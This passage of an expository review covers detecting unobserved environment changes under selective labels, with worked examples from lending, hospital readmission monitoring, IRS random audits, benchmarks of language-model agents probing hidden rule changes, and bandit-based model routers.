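Even with that sequence, the monitor misclassified an environment with a strong headwind as the standard one, which has a mild headwind, in all 20 repetitions of the main experiment. The agent's average return was 996 in the strong wind and 2,000 in the standard environment. If the wind had picked up, the chirp would probably have missed a change that halved the agent's return, while a reward monitor could have detected it.

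The changes in these tests, to gravity, friction and wind, affect the robot wherever it is, so a test at the starting position can reveal them. A change in a distant room wouldn't affect the response at the starting position, so the test sequence would have to go to that room, which makes it a form of forced exploration. On the two routes, the operator could schedule one trip by B every Monday. If an alarm takes 12.5 visits, detecting the bridge would take about three months. The operator could retrain the agent meanwhile without disturbing the test, because the Monday trips don't depend on the agent's policy.

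A fixed sequence also needs a fixed starting point, which many physical systems can't provide. For those systems, Vicco Zarate and Vicco suggest adding small test movements to the agent's own actions. These movements would start from wherever the agent is, so the test would again cover only the places on its path.

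## What happens when decisions determine which outcomes are recorded?

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so its records contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. Outcomes recorded only for the cases that a decision rule accepted, tested or treated are called *selective labels*. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if they release the defendant. An operator can check route B for changes by sending a vehicle along it every Monday, but to run the same kind of test, a lender would have to give loans to people it expects to default.

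### Rejected applicants who become good risks

Suppose a lender earns 10 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 40 on each default, so lending is profitable if more than 80% repay. In one district only 60% of past borrowers repaid, so the lender now rejects everyone who lives there. Then a large employer opens nearby, and 95% of the district's applicants would now repay. The lender forgoes an average profit of 7.5 on each one it rejects, but as in the example of the bridge on route B, its records don't reflect the change, because it makes no loans there.

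If things get worse in a district where the lender approves loans, it will see the defaults. It can therefore detect wrong approvals from its own data, but not wrong rejections, because it never sees whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Selective labels also distort measures of accuracy. Say the lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 665 of them repay, so 95% of its approvals were correct. Its accuracy across all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 66.5%, if everyone it rejected would have repaid, to 96.5%, if they would all have defaulted. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that this matters for regulation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a figure based only on recorded outcomes may overstate accuracy.

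Importance weighting can't correct for missing outcomes if some cases have no chance of being recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. The paper suggests filling in the missing outcome with the experts' judgement in cases that experts almost always reject. A model trained this way won't rate a defendant as safe when every judge would detain them.

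The method assumes that experts who agree are right. If they were right once but the facts have since changed, the method adds their outdated judgement to the training data. In the lending example, it would record every new applicant from the district as a default.

### How retraining can make things worse

A decision system can also change the population it makes predictions about. For example, if a lender relies on credit scores, applicants have a reason to raise theirs. *Performative prediction* is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later applied to. In the framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, the distribution $D(\theta)$ of applicants and outcomes depends on which model $\theta$ is deployed. The lender deploys a model, fits the next one to the resulting data, and repeats.

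Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a *stable* model, meaning one that is the best fit to the population it produces, if

$$\eta = \frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, $\beta$ how strongly the data affect the slope of the training loss, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\eta$. The proof assumes the lender sees everyone's outcome.

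*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go wrong without that assumption. In its counterexample, the population doesn't react to the model. Every applicant would repay, and each has one feature $x$, which is $-1$ for 90% of them and $1$ for the other 10%. The model has one parameter $\theta$, which can be anything from 0 to some limit $B$, and it predicts that an applicant will repay with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. The lender approves everyone whose score $\theta x$ is at least 0.

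If the lender saw every outcome, its average training loss would be

$$0.9\ln(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\ln(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

This rises with $\theta$, so the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a score of 0, and the lender approves them all. But if the lender starts with any $\theta$ above 0, it rejects everyone with $x=-1$, and its data contain only applicants with $x=1$, who all repay. On these data the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ rises, so retraining moves $\theta$ to $B$ and keeps it there. Since $\theta$ must lie between 0 and $B$, this is as far from the best choice as it can get. The lender keeps rejecting 90% of applicants, although all of those it rejects would repay.

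With $B=3$, the model would look excellent on the recorded outcomes, where its loss is 0.05. It predicts a 95% chance of repayment for the people it accepts. Its loss on the whole population is 2.75, compared with 0.69 for $\theta=0$.

This model is unusually rigid because raising one group's score lowers the other's. Each repaid loan therefore counts as evidence against the people the lender rejects. Giving each group its own parameter would avoid this error, but there would still be no data on the rejected group.

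Extending the example shows how a change can go undetected. Suppose applicants with $x=-1$ used to default every time, so $B$ was the best model. If they all start to repay, the best model becomes $\theta=0$. But the data on accepted applicants stay the same, so retraining returns $B$ both before and after the change.

### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does have. For each one, it needs a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the probability of repayment. If nothing is known, these are 0 and 1. Write $\ell_1$ for the model's loss if the applicant would repay and $\ell_0$ for its loss if not. With repayment probability $a$, the expected loss is $\ell_0 + a(\ell_1-\ell_0)$. This is a straight line in $a$, so it is highest at one of the two limits. The method trains on a smooth function that is always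 slightly above that maximum,

$$\ell_0 + \ln\bigl(e^{\,l(\ell_1-\ell_0)} + e^{\,u(\ell_1-\ell_0)}\bigr),$$

and uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants.

For models like the one above, a single round of this training ends at most

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E\bigl[(1-O)(u-l)\bigr]$$

from where training on all outcomes would have ended. $O$ is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, and $R$ is a limit on the size of the features. The error is therefore small if the lender rejects few people or knows a lot about those it rejects. Over many rounds, the distance to the stable model is eventually no more than the largest such one-round gap divided by $1-\eta$. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that the models settle down, only that they stay within this distance.

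In the counterexample, with limits of 0 and 1, the worst-case method gives $\theta \approx 0.105$ instead of $B$. This is very close to the right value of 0, but because it is above 0, the lender still rejects the same 90% of applicants, now with a predicted repayment probability of 47% instead of 5%. Getting the parameters nearly right doesn't guarantee the right decisions. The method never uses the rejected applicants' outcomes, so the result would be the same if they would all default.

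Data on similar accepted applicants can give better limits on a rejected applicant's probability of repayment. Suppose this probability changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted applicants two units away repay 60% of the time, the rejected applicant's probability is between 30% and 90%. These intervals can only get narrower as the lender accepts more kinds of people.

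That last property causes errors when the environment changes, because the method still treats loans from before the change as exact knowledge. In the district example, the old loans would set both limits at 60%, so the new rate of 95% would be outside them. The method lets repayment depend on the model, but it doesn't allow for changes from other causes.

### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 50%. Each model raises the credit scores of people who are more likely than not to repay and lowers everyone else's. The training objective also penalises differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants.

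The worst-case method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible, and it ended closer to the stable model than any other method in the comparison. The average interval for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points, spanning roughly 16% to 24%. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further from the stable model, and adding data from previous rounds barely helped. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because it needs every applicant to have some chance of acceptance.

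These results support the method for a population in which the rejected applicants really are poor risks. The main experiment kept the link between applicants' features and repayment the same in all 400 rounds, so it didn't test what happens when a rejected group becomes more likely to repay.

The lender also needs to know how fast repayment can vary between similar applicants, and it can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. When experts can't supply the figure, Valdrighi and colleagues suggest estimating it by accepting some applicants at random, so even a method designed for missing outcomes may need some random decisions. With 200 random acceptances, their cautious estimate averaged 0.46, when the true value was 0.15. The estimate was 0.29 with 2,000 acceptances and 0.21 with 10,000. Using 0.29 raised the loss by only 0.001, and using a figure 50% too high or too low made almost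 no difference.

### Monitors that don't use outcomes

Outcomes for accepted applicants can also be missing for a long time, because a loan may take one to three years to end. Until then, many lenders monitor the applications and the model's predictions.

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four such monitors on 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club. He trained a model on loans from 2008 and applied it unchanged to each later year. Two monitors use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a histogram has moved from its reference. One tracks the model's scores and the other the applicants' features. The third monitor measures how uncertain the predictions are, and the fourth measures how far the distribution of the model's confidence has shifted.

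Solozobov then altered the data. In some versions, he added noise to three features. In others, he changed some repayments to defaults and some defaults to repayments. The table shows the readings for 2013.

| Alteration | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Uncertainty | Confidence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| 25% of outcomes flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
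| Noise in features | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |

Flipping a quarter of the borrowers' outcomes changed none of the monitors' readings, in 2013 or any other year. The monitors use only the features and the predictions, which the model computes from the features, so changing the outcomes alone cannot change the readings. Solozobov therefore treats the result as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitors, rather than as a discovery.

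Unlike on route B, the platform approved these loans and will eventually learn how they turned out, so a monitor that reads repayments could detect the change once the loans fall due. Real changes in repayment may also come with changes in who applies, which these monitors could pick up, but those changes might not stand out. Even on unaltered data, the combined monitor rated every year from 2011 to 2018 as "critical" because the applicants had changed so much since 2008. The data also contain only accepted loans, so they cannot show how rejected applicants might have done.

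### When treatment hides a model's errors

A hospital may record the outcome of every case and still misjudge its model, because predictions lead to treatment and treatment changes outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within a month, and 60 of them would return without a follow-up appointment. Doctors give all 100 an appointment, which halves the risk, so only 30 return and the model looks wrong about the other 70. At another hospital, only 30 of the 100 flagged patients would return without an appointment, and the appointments have no effect. The two hospitals have identical records, although the first has a much better model.

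*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for a model that predicts each patient's risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment. The doctor sees the predictions and decides whether to schedule the appointment. The paper measures the model's accuracy by its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who actually are, and its *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of patients predicted not to be readmitted who actually aren't.

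Treatment can also hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose the model expects 100 patients to do well without an appointment. Of these, 50 have a 5% risk of readmission and 50 have a 25% risk, so the NPV would be 85% if nobody had an appointment. But the doctors see who looks less well and schedule appointments for 40 of the riskier 50. Among the 60 patients left without one, an average of 5 are readmitted, so the measured NPV is 91.7%. If the riskier group's risk then rises to 45%, the true NPV falls by ten points to 75%, but the measured NPV falls by only about three, to 88.3%. A monitor that tracks the measured NPV would therefore take much longer to detect the decline.

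Propensity weights can correct this. A riskier patient had a one in five chance of going without an appointment, so each of the ten who went without one counts five times. That restores the true figures on average, though the estimate is noisier because it rests on ten patients. If the doctors had scheduled appointments for all 50 riskier patients, there would be no patients without appointments to reweight. Feng and colleagues note that this is more likely to happen when a model is accurate, since doctors who trust a model follow it more closely.

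### What to monitor

Feng and colleagues compare three standards that a hospital could hold the model to:

1. The average PPV and NPV stay above set limits, for patients with and without appointments.
2. The PPV and NPV stay above set limits in each of several chosen subgroups as well.
3. The model isn't overconfident for any kind of patient. If it predicts a 10% risk, for example, the true risk shouldn't be much higher than 10%, and if it predicts 90%, the true risk shouldn't be much lower.

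Doctors already know how to read averages, but an average can hide a problem in one subgroup. Checking subgroups helps if the problem is in one the hospital chose to check, though more tests mean more chances of a false alarm. The third standard is the strictest and the hardest to interpret, because an alarm might mean that the model has got worse or that it was never right for some small group of patients.

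Unlike the other two standards, the third needs no propensity weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk under the treatment that the patient actually received. If doctors decide freely, the hospital must run a separate study of how they choose before it can use the other two. In that case, all three standards also assume that the records include everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. This assumption isn't necessary if the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities.

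The researchers tested CUSUM-style monitors for all three standards, with and without randomisation, along with a naive monitor that ignores the effect of treatment. In each of twelve simulated scenarios, patients' risks changed after the 500th patient. The scenarios varied in the size of the change (10 or 20 percentage points), whether it applied to patients with or without appointments, and whether it affected all of those patients, a subgroup that the monitor was checking, or a subgroup that it wasn't. The researchers set the alarm limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

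The naive monitor was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. It was fast in the first case because the measured PPV had already dropped when doctors started to act on the predictions, so the monitor was partway to an alarm before anything had gone wrong. A monitor like this can raise too many alarms or too few, depending on which patients the doctors treat.

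Among the monitors that corrected for treatment, the one that checked for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients. This is good evidence for the kinds of change simulated, but Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals run their own simulations with a wider range of scenarios.

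Randomising appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it down when the change affected patients without them. Doctors left to themselves scheduled fewer appointments, so randomisation produced more data on the first group and less on the second. Randomisation made little difference to the overconfidence monitor, and Feng and colleagues consider using that monitor with ordinary hospital data a reasonable choice. The monitor still needs some patients of every kind to have appointments and some to go without.

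### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. A hospital can keep a *holdout set*, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the prediction, to learn what happens without it. Both are forms of forced exploration, but here each probe affects a person.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learns whether a tax return is correct only by auditing it, and it directs most of its audits at returns that look suspicious. Since 2001 it has also audited a random sample under its National Research Program. It uses these random audits to estimate the *tax gap* (the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time), find new kinds of underpayment, and train a system that scores returns for targeted audits. If the IRS trained that system only on returns it already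 suspected, a new form of evasion among people with low scores could go unnoticed.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could both maximize reward and produce population estimates. Their method is called Adaptive Bin Sampling.

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
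2. The method groups the returns into bins with similar predictions. It can also set aside the very highest predictions for certain audit.
3. It draws a bin at random, favouring those with high predictions, and then picks a return at random from that bin.
4. After the audits, it weights each result by one over the probability of selecting that return.

The weights make the estimate of average underpayment correct on average. A setting controls how strongly the method favours high predictions, and so how it trades revenue against precision.

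The researchers tested this on random audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, so every method began with two years of random selection. "Greedy" always audits the returns with the highest predictions and estimates the average from its model. An audit counts as "no change" if it finds less than $200.

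| Method | Revenue | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precise | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling brought in more than three times as much revenue as random audits and nearly as much as the greedy method. Its estimates had almost no systematic error, but they varied a lot. When systematic error and variation are combined, the version with the highest revenue was typically off by about 31%, compared with roughly 19% for the greedy method and 15% for random selection. For a single year, the greedy estimate would usually have been closer to the truth than that version's.

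The argument for the unbiased method is that nobody can measure the greedy method's bias from its own audits. The researchers knew the bias was 16% only because they could compare the greedy estimate with random audits. If people with low scores began to cheat more, the bias could grow unnoticed. Adaptive Bin Sampling would include such a change in its estimate, but because that estimate has a spread of 31%, the change would have to be large or last for several years to be noticeable. Henderson and colleagues also argue that the IRS's policy of using unbiased estimates rules out the greedy method, however accurate it is in one dataset.

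### How many random audits are enough?

Suppose a new tax scheme appears on one return in 1,000. The chance that 3,000 random audits include none of these returns is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{3000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05.$$

So even 3,000 audits miss the scheme completely about 5% of the time, and that assumes examiners recognise it whenever they come across it. The IRS estimates that its examiners fail to detect nearly half of all underreporting by individuals, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The table shows the chance of missing the scheme if examiners always spot it and if they spot it half the time.

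| Random audits | Missed if examiners always spot it | Missed if they spot it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 22% | 47% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 14% |
| 14,000 | under 0.001% | 0.1% |

Finding one case may not be enough either, because a single odd return doesn't look like a trend. To have a 95% chance of finding at least five cases, the IRS would need about 9,150 random audits, even if examiners caught every case they audited. Targeted audits can't replace random ones if the scheme appears on returns with low scores.

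GAO reports that the IRS's research sample shrank from 45,000 returns in 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2014, and to about 4,000 in 2018. The 2021 sample also had 4,000, but the IRS had redesigned it, and machine learning models now help select the returns. Only 1,500 come from across the whole population, and the other 2,500 are those most likely to owe a lot more tax. The IRS groups the 1,500 by how much it might learn from them about new or rarely seen kinds of underpayment, which could improve its chances of catching a new scheme. IRS officials nevertheless expect the smaller sample to make the tax gap estimate less certain.

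Random audits are also slow. A law passed in 2025 lets people deduct part of their overtime pay, and 25 million had claimed the deduction by mid-April 2026. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) finds this number suspiciously high, because the Tax Policy Center, where she works, had estimated that only 9% of taxpaying households would benefit. She expects no reliable figures on compliance before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

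### Objections to random decisions, and replies

Random decisions cost money. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, purely random audits brought in $31 million less than greedy ones. The IRS cited declining resources when it cut its research sample, and it has since lost more staff, with the loss reaching 19% by October 2025 according to Holtzblatt.

The ethical objection is that random decisions burden people who have done nothing to deserve it. More than half of the random audits found nothing worth collecting, compared with just over a third of the greedy ones. Critics of the IRS programme have complained about this burden, and an audit that finds nothing can make people less willing to comply in future. Random decisions can do more harm in other settings. A random loan can leave a borrower with a debt they can't repay, a random medical decision can deprive a patient of useful care,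 and a random release on bail can put others at risk.

One reply is that the sample can be small. The lender in the earlier example loses an average of 10 on each loan to the district if 60% still repay. At $\alpha = 0.01$, CUSUM needs about 14 loans to detect a rise to 95%, so the test costs about 140 if nothing has changed. If the rate has risen and the lender turns away 1,000 people a year, it forgoes 7,500 a year in profit. The test costs much less than that, but the lender has to wait for the loans to fall due. It also has to keep making such loans, since a sample from last year can't reveal a change this year. And if it rejects applicants from 100 districts, it needs about 14 loans in each.

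Another reply is to randomise mainly near the threshold, where either decision would be reasonable. A loan to someone with an estimated 78% chance of repaying loses only 1 on average, a tenth as much as a loan in the district. Randomising there is also easier to justify to the people affected, because no one gets a decision that looks clearly wrong. But if the lender randomises *only* near the threshold, it will never find out that the district has improved, because its old estimate of 60% for the district is too far below the 80% threshold.

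A compromise is to let the probability fall with distance from the threshold without reaching zero, as in the randomised data in the study by Feng and colleagues. If the predicted risks with and without an appointment are equal, the patient has a 50% chance of getting one. If the risks differ by 50 percentage points, the patient has a 27% chance of the option that looks worse, compared with 5% when the simulated doctors decide for themselves. The chance never falls below 12% in the randomised data. A real hospital would probably find 27% far too high for a gap that large. It could choose a lower minimum, but would then have to wait longer to detect a change.

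Avoiding random decisions also raises an ethical problem, because it harms the people the system wrongly rejects. In Valdrighi and colleagues' counterexample, these people are 90% of applicants, and they can't prove that they would repay because nobody lends to them. Whether making a few risky loans to find out is justified depends on who bears the loss. A lender can absorb it or forgive the debts of borrowers it approved at random. Courts have no comparable remedy when a defendant released at random hurts someone, and they can't run the test where the law forbids release.

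## Do language model agents look for changes they are not shown?

A *language model agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and reads the results. Unlike a bandit algorithm, it can read a warning that conditions may change and work out what to check. If agents did this well, operators would have less need for fixed probe schedules. The agents tested so far do it unevenly, and many hardly do it at all.

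### A hidden rule that changes without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent plans production in a factory. For each work order, it can keep the current sequence, rearrange it, authorise overtime or move the work to another line. Each work order lists eight numbers, such as the remaining labour hours. Three of them determine the best action, by a rule the agent doesn't know. The rule may add up the three, follow the weakest or the strongest, or take them in order of priority and follow the first decisive one. An episode has 12 batches of eight work orders.

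1. Before each batch, the agent may submit up to 16 made-up cases as probes and see what all four actions would earn on each. It may also skip this step.
2. It then chooses an action for each of the eight real cases and sees what that action earned.
3. The software removes the real cases and the agent's choices from its context but keeps the scores. The results of probes stay.
4. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the three, and another factor reverses its effect.

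The main measure is *calibrated accuracy*, which gives partial credit for nearly optimal choices. Random choices average 0% and perfect ones score 100%. The agent also states which factors matter and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. *Change recognition* measures how well the differences between these two statements match the true changes.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change recognition | Episodes with identical statements |
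|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67% | 88 | 10.3 | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 99 | 7.0 | 48% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 113 | 16.0 | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 42 | 5.5 | 26% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 23 | 0.7 | 10% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 21% | 13 | 0.1 | 10% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8 | 1.0 | 14% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 5 | 0.2 | 6% | 33% |

Probes cost nothing, and an agent could make 192 of them per episode. Most models used only a small part of that allowance.

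### Did the agents notice?

In 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes with both statements, the agent gave exactly the same statement before and after the change. For the weakest models, repeating a statement is little evidence of whether they noticed the change. Llama identified the original three factors in only 0.4% of episodes, so it had almost no correct knowledge to revise. GPT-6 Luna is a clearer case because it identified the factors in 21% of episodes, but it repeated its statement in 66% and retried fewer than one old probe per episode.

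The agents had a strong signal that something was wrong. The change altered the best action in about half of the later cases. In the six models that had learned something, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change and was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level in the last two batches. This change is like the roadworks on route A, which lower the agent's own success rate. A change like the bridge on route B, which does not affect the agent's scores, would be harder to notice.

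Wang and colleagues also ran seven of the models on a version in which the rule never changes, which shows whether a change leads to more searching. GPT-6 Sol made 57 probes per episode when the rule stayed the same and 99 when it changed. DeepSeek went from 85 to 113. The other five made at most nine more probes, so only two of the seven clearly searched more when their knowledge was out of date.

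The simplest way to check for a change here is to repeat an old probe. The rule has no randomness, so a different result means the rule has changed. Within each of the better models, episodes with more repeats tended to have better change recognition. The correlation between repeats and recognition was 0.37 across all models together and 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B alone. But an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to repeat a probe, so the correlation doesn't prove that repeating helped.

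Comparisons between models give weaker evidence. The correlation is 0.86 for the raw number of repeats, but it falls to 0.45 and is no longer statistically significant when repeats are divided by the number of earlier probes. DeepSeek repeated more probes than Gemini and recognised fewer changes.

The instructions may have discouraged the agents from looking for changes. They include a warning that the rule may change, but also advice against redundant probes, such as repeating the same case. An agent that followed this advice strictly would never have repeated a case, which is the simplest way to check for a change.

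### More probes or better ones?

Wang and colleagues changed one condition at a time for the same seven models. The averages below cover all seven.

| Variation | Effect on calibrated accuracy | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | – | 23% |
| The rule never changes | +5.3 points | – |
| Past cases and choices stay visible | +10.3 points | 21% |
| The agent must probe before every batch | −1.4 points | 26% |

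Requiring agents to probe raised the average number of probes from 43 to 63. Accuracy fell slightly, but the drop isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-6 Luna made three times as many probes as before, and its accuracy fell by 3 points, while GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 8 points.

Wang and colleagues infer that agents probably fail because they choose their probes poorly. Forcing agents to probe didn't help, so the problem probably isn't too little probing. Supplying the evidence did help, which suggests that agents can learn from it. The researchers note that they didn't measure the quality of probes directly.

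An agent can find the effect of a number by comparing two probes that differ only in that number. But if the result depends only on the weakest factor, altering any other factor changes nothing, so the agent must first find the weakest one. For the same reason, a repeated probe can give its old result after a change if the factor that changed isn't the weakest in that probe. Sixteen probes with arbitrary values could therefore reveal less than two well-chosen ones.

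The same data suggest that poor probes aren't the only problem. Keeping past cases visible raised accuracy by 10 points but did not improve change recognition, and agents identified the relevant factors about 60% of the time either way. They may have copied what worked in similar cases without understanding the rule any better, in which case the gain is little evidence of an ability to detect changes. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell by 4 points. With past cases visible, it made 17 probes per episode instead of 42 and almost stopped repeating old ones, so it was relying on cases that the change had made obsolete.

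In an episode that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Sol chose a good pair of probes but still drew the wrong conclusion. A production line had needed stronger intervention when its output was falling, but after the change it needed stronger intervention when output was rising. Sol submitted two probes that differed only in the trend of output. The results pointed to the new direction, since authorising overtime with rising output earned 0.12 instead of −0.08. In the next batch, Sol still chose the strongest intervention for a line with steeply falling output, which earned −0.33, while the best action would have earned 0.5. At the end of the episode, it still reported the old direction.

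Reversals like this one were hard for every model. Across all eight models, the agents recognised 34% of the factors that had entered or left the rule but only 11% of the reversals. The scoring explains part of the gap, because a reversal counts only if the agent has the direction right both before and after the change.

The benchmark covers a narrow set of conditions. Every change has the same form and keeps the rule in the same family. Agents know that a change is possible, and they can probe without giving up any reward, unlike an agent that must take route B to learn about it. Four of the eight models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The benchmark did not test any Claude model, GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, took only the standard test, so nobody knows whether better evidence would help it too. The 67% is the best score among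 these eight models, and stronger models may do better.

### A change that the agent has to trigger

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test a case closer to a blind spot. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, some resembling simple video games. The agent first explores a world without reward for as long as it chooses, and can reset it at any time. It then enters an altered version in which one rule changes at some point. It must report finding the change and pick the first frame that shows it. Picking that frame or the one just before it earns full marks, a later frame earns less, and any frame before those two earns nothing.

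The altered rule takes effect only when the state and the agent's action meet a certain condition. Until then, the agent sees the world behave exactly as before, like an agent that stays on route A. A program that acted at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of runs on average, but never triggered it in two of the worlds.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The people did better at detecting changes, predicting hidden parts of the grid, and planning. Claude Opus 4.6, tested later, scored highest of any model, with 39.9% overall, while people scored 90.2%. It did worst on change detection, scoring 19.8%, compared with 44.2% on prediction and 55.8% on planning.

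The comparison favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one. People also watched a moving picture, whereas the models read the grid as lists of colour names. The gap would be smaller for a typical participant, and newer models may have narrowed it further.

People reset the world at least once in every environment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never did so in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it. The overlap between their actions before and after averaged 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating the same actions from the same starting point is a controlled experiment, much like the fixed test sequence for the running robot. Warrier and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the human advantage, but note that they found only an association.

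Warrier and colleagues gave one program the exact code of every world, but it still did worse than people at detecting changes. It ran the original and altered versions with the same random actions and reported the first difference. Random actions may fail to trigger the change, and in the 17 worlds with chance events, two runs can differ even when no rule has changed.

In both benchmarks, the agent has been warned and its only task is to understand its environment. The benchmarks don't measure how often an agent with an ordinary job and no warning would stop to check whether its knowledge is still correct.

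### Routers that see one answer at a time

The same problem arises for a *model router*, which sends each request to one of several language models, usually to save money by using expensive models only where they help. It receives only the chosen model's answer, so choosing a model is a bandit problem in which each model is an arm. Providers sometimes update a model without telling users, so its quality can change while its name and price stay the same.

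Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router designed for such changes. It summarises each request as 26 numbers $x$ and sends it to the model with the highest value of

$$\hat q(x) + \alpha\sqrt{v(x)} - \text{cost penalty}.$$

Here $\hat q(x)$ is the model's estimated quality on such requests, $v(x)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The cost penalty rises when recent spending exceeds the operator's budget.

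The router discounts old data by multiplying their weight by 0.997 for each new request. A result counts half as much after 231 requests and about 5% as much after 1,000. For a model that isn't in use, discounting shrinks the whole record evenly, so the estimated quality stays where it was. Only the uncertainty grows. After $k$ requests without use, the router divides by a shrinking number:

$$v_k = \frac{v_0}{\max(0.997^k,\ 1/200)}.$$

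The limit of 1/200 caps the uncertainty bonus at about 14 times its original size. Without a limit, the bonus would eventually force the router to try an idle model regardless of its price.

Taberner-Miller tested a silent loss of quality in a simulation with three models. Average quality was 0.793 for Llama-3.1-8B at \$0.00003 per request, 0.923 for Mistral Large at \$0.0005, and 0.932 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at \$0.015. After 608 requests, Mistral's quality fell to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. After another 608, its quality returned to normal.

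With a medium budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50% during the bad period, then raised it to only 54% over the 608 requests after the recovery. Average answer quality was 0.885 before the bad period and 0.863 after the recovery. The simulation used stored answers, each with an immediate score from another language model, so feedback in a live service would probably be slower and noisier.

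The router could detect the loss because it was using Mistral at the time, and it could detect the recovery because Mistral was still handling half the requests. Neither part of the experiment shows what happens with a model that the router has stopped using.

### Would an improvement in an idle model be noticed?

A second experiment comes closer, because Mistral's quality falls as low as 0.05 before it recovers. After the worst losses, answer quality over the next 608 requests averaged about 90% of its original level. Sending every request to Llama would also have reached about 90%, so the router had apparently made little use of the recovered Mistral. Over 1,216 requests, the average was 93%, so the router did start using Mistral again.

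A router stops using a failing model as soon as the model's estimate drops below another model's, so the estimate never gets close to 0.05. A small bonus can then be enough to make the router try the model again, which makes its return less surprising. A model that has always looked clearly worse would need a larger bonus.

Suppose a fourth model costs the same as Mistral and has an average quality of 0.85, so the router never uses it. Its provider then improves it to 0.98. The router receives no information about the improvement and loses 0.057 in quality on every request it sends to Mistral. It needs a bonus of at least 0.073 to try the new version, the difference between Mistral's quality of 0.923 and the fourth model's old quality of 0.85.

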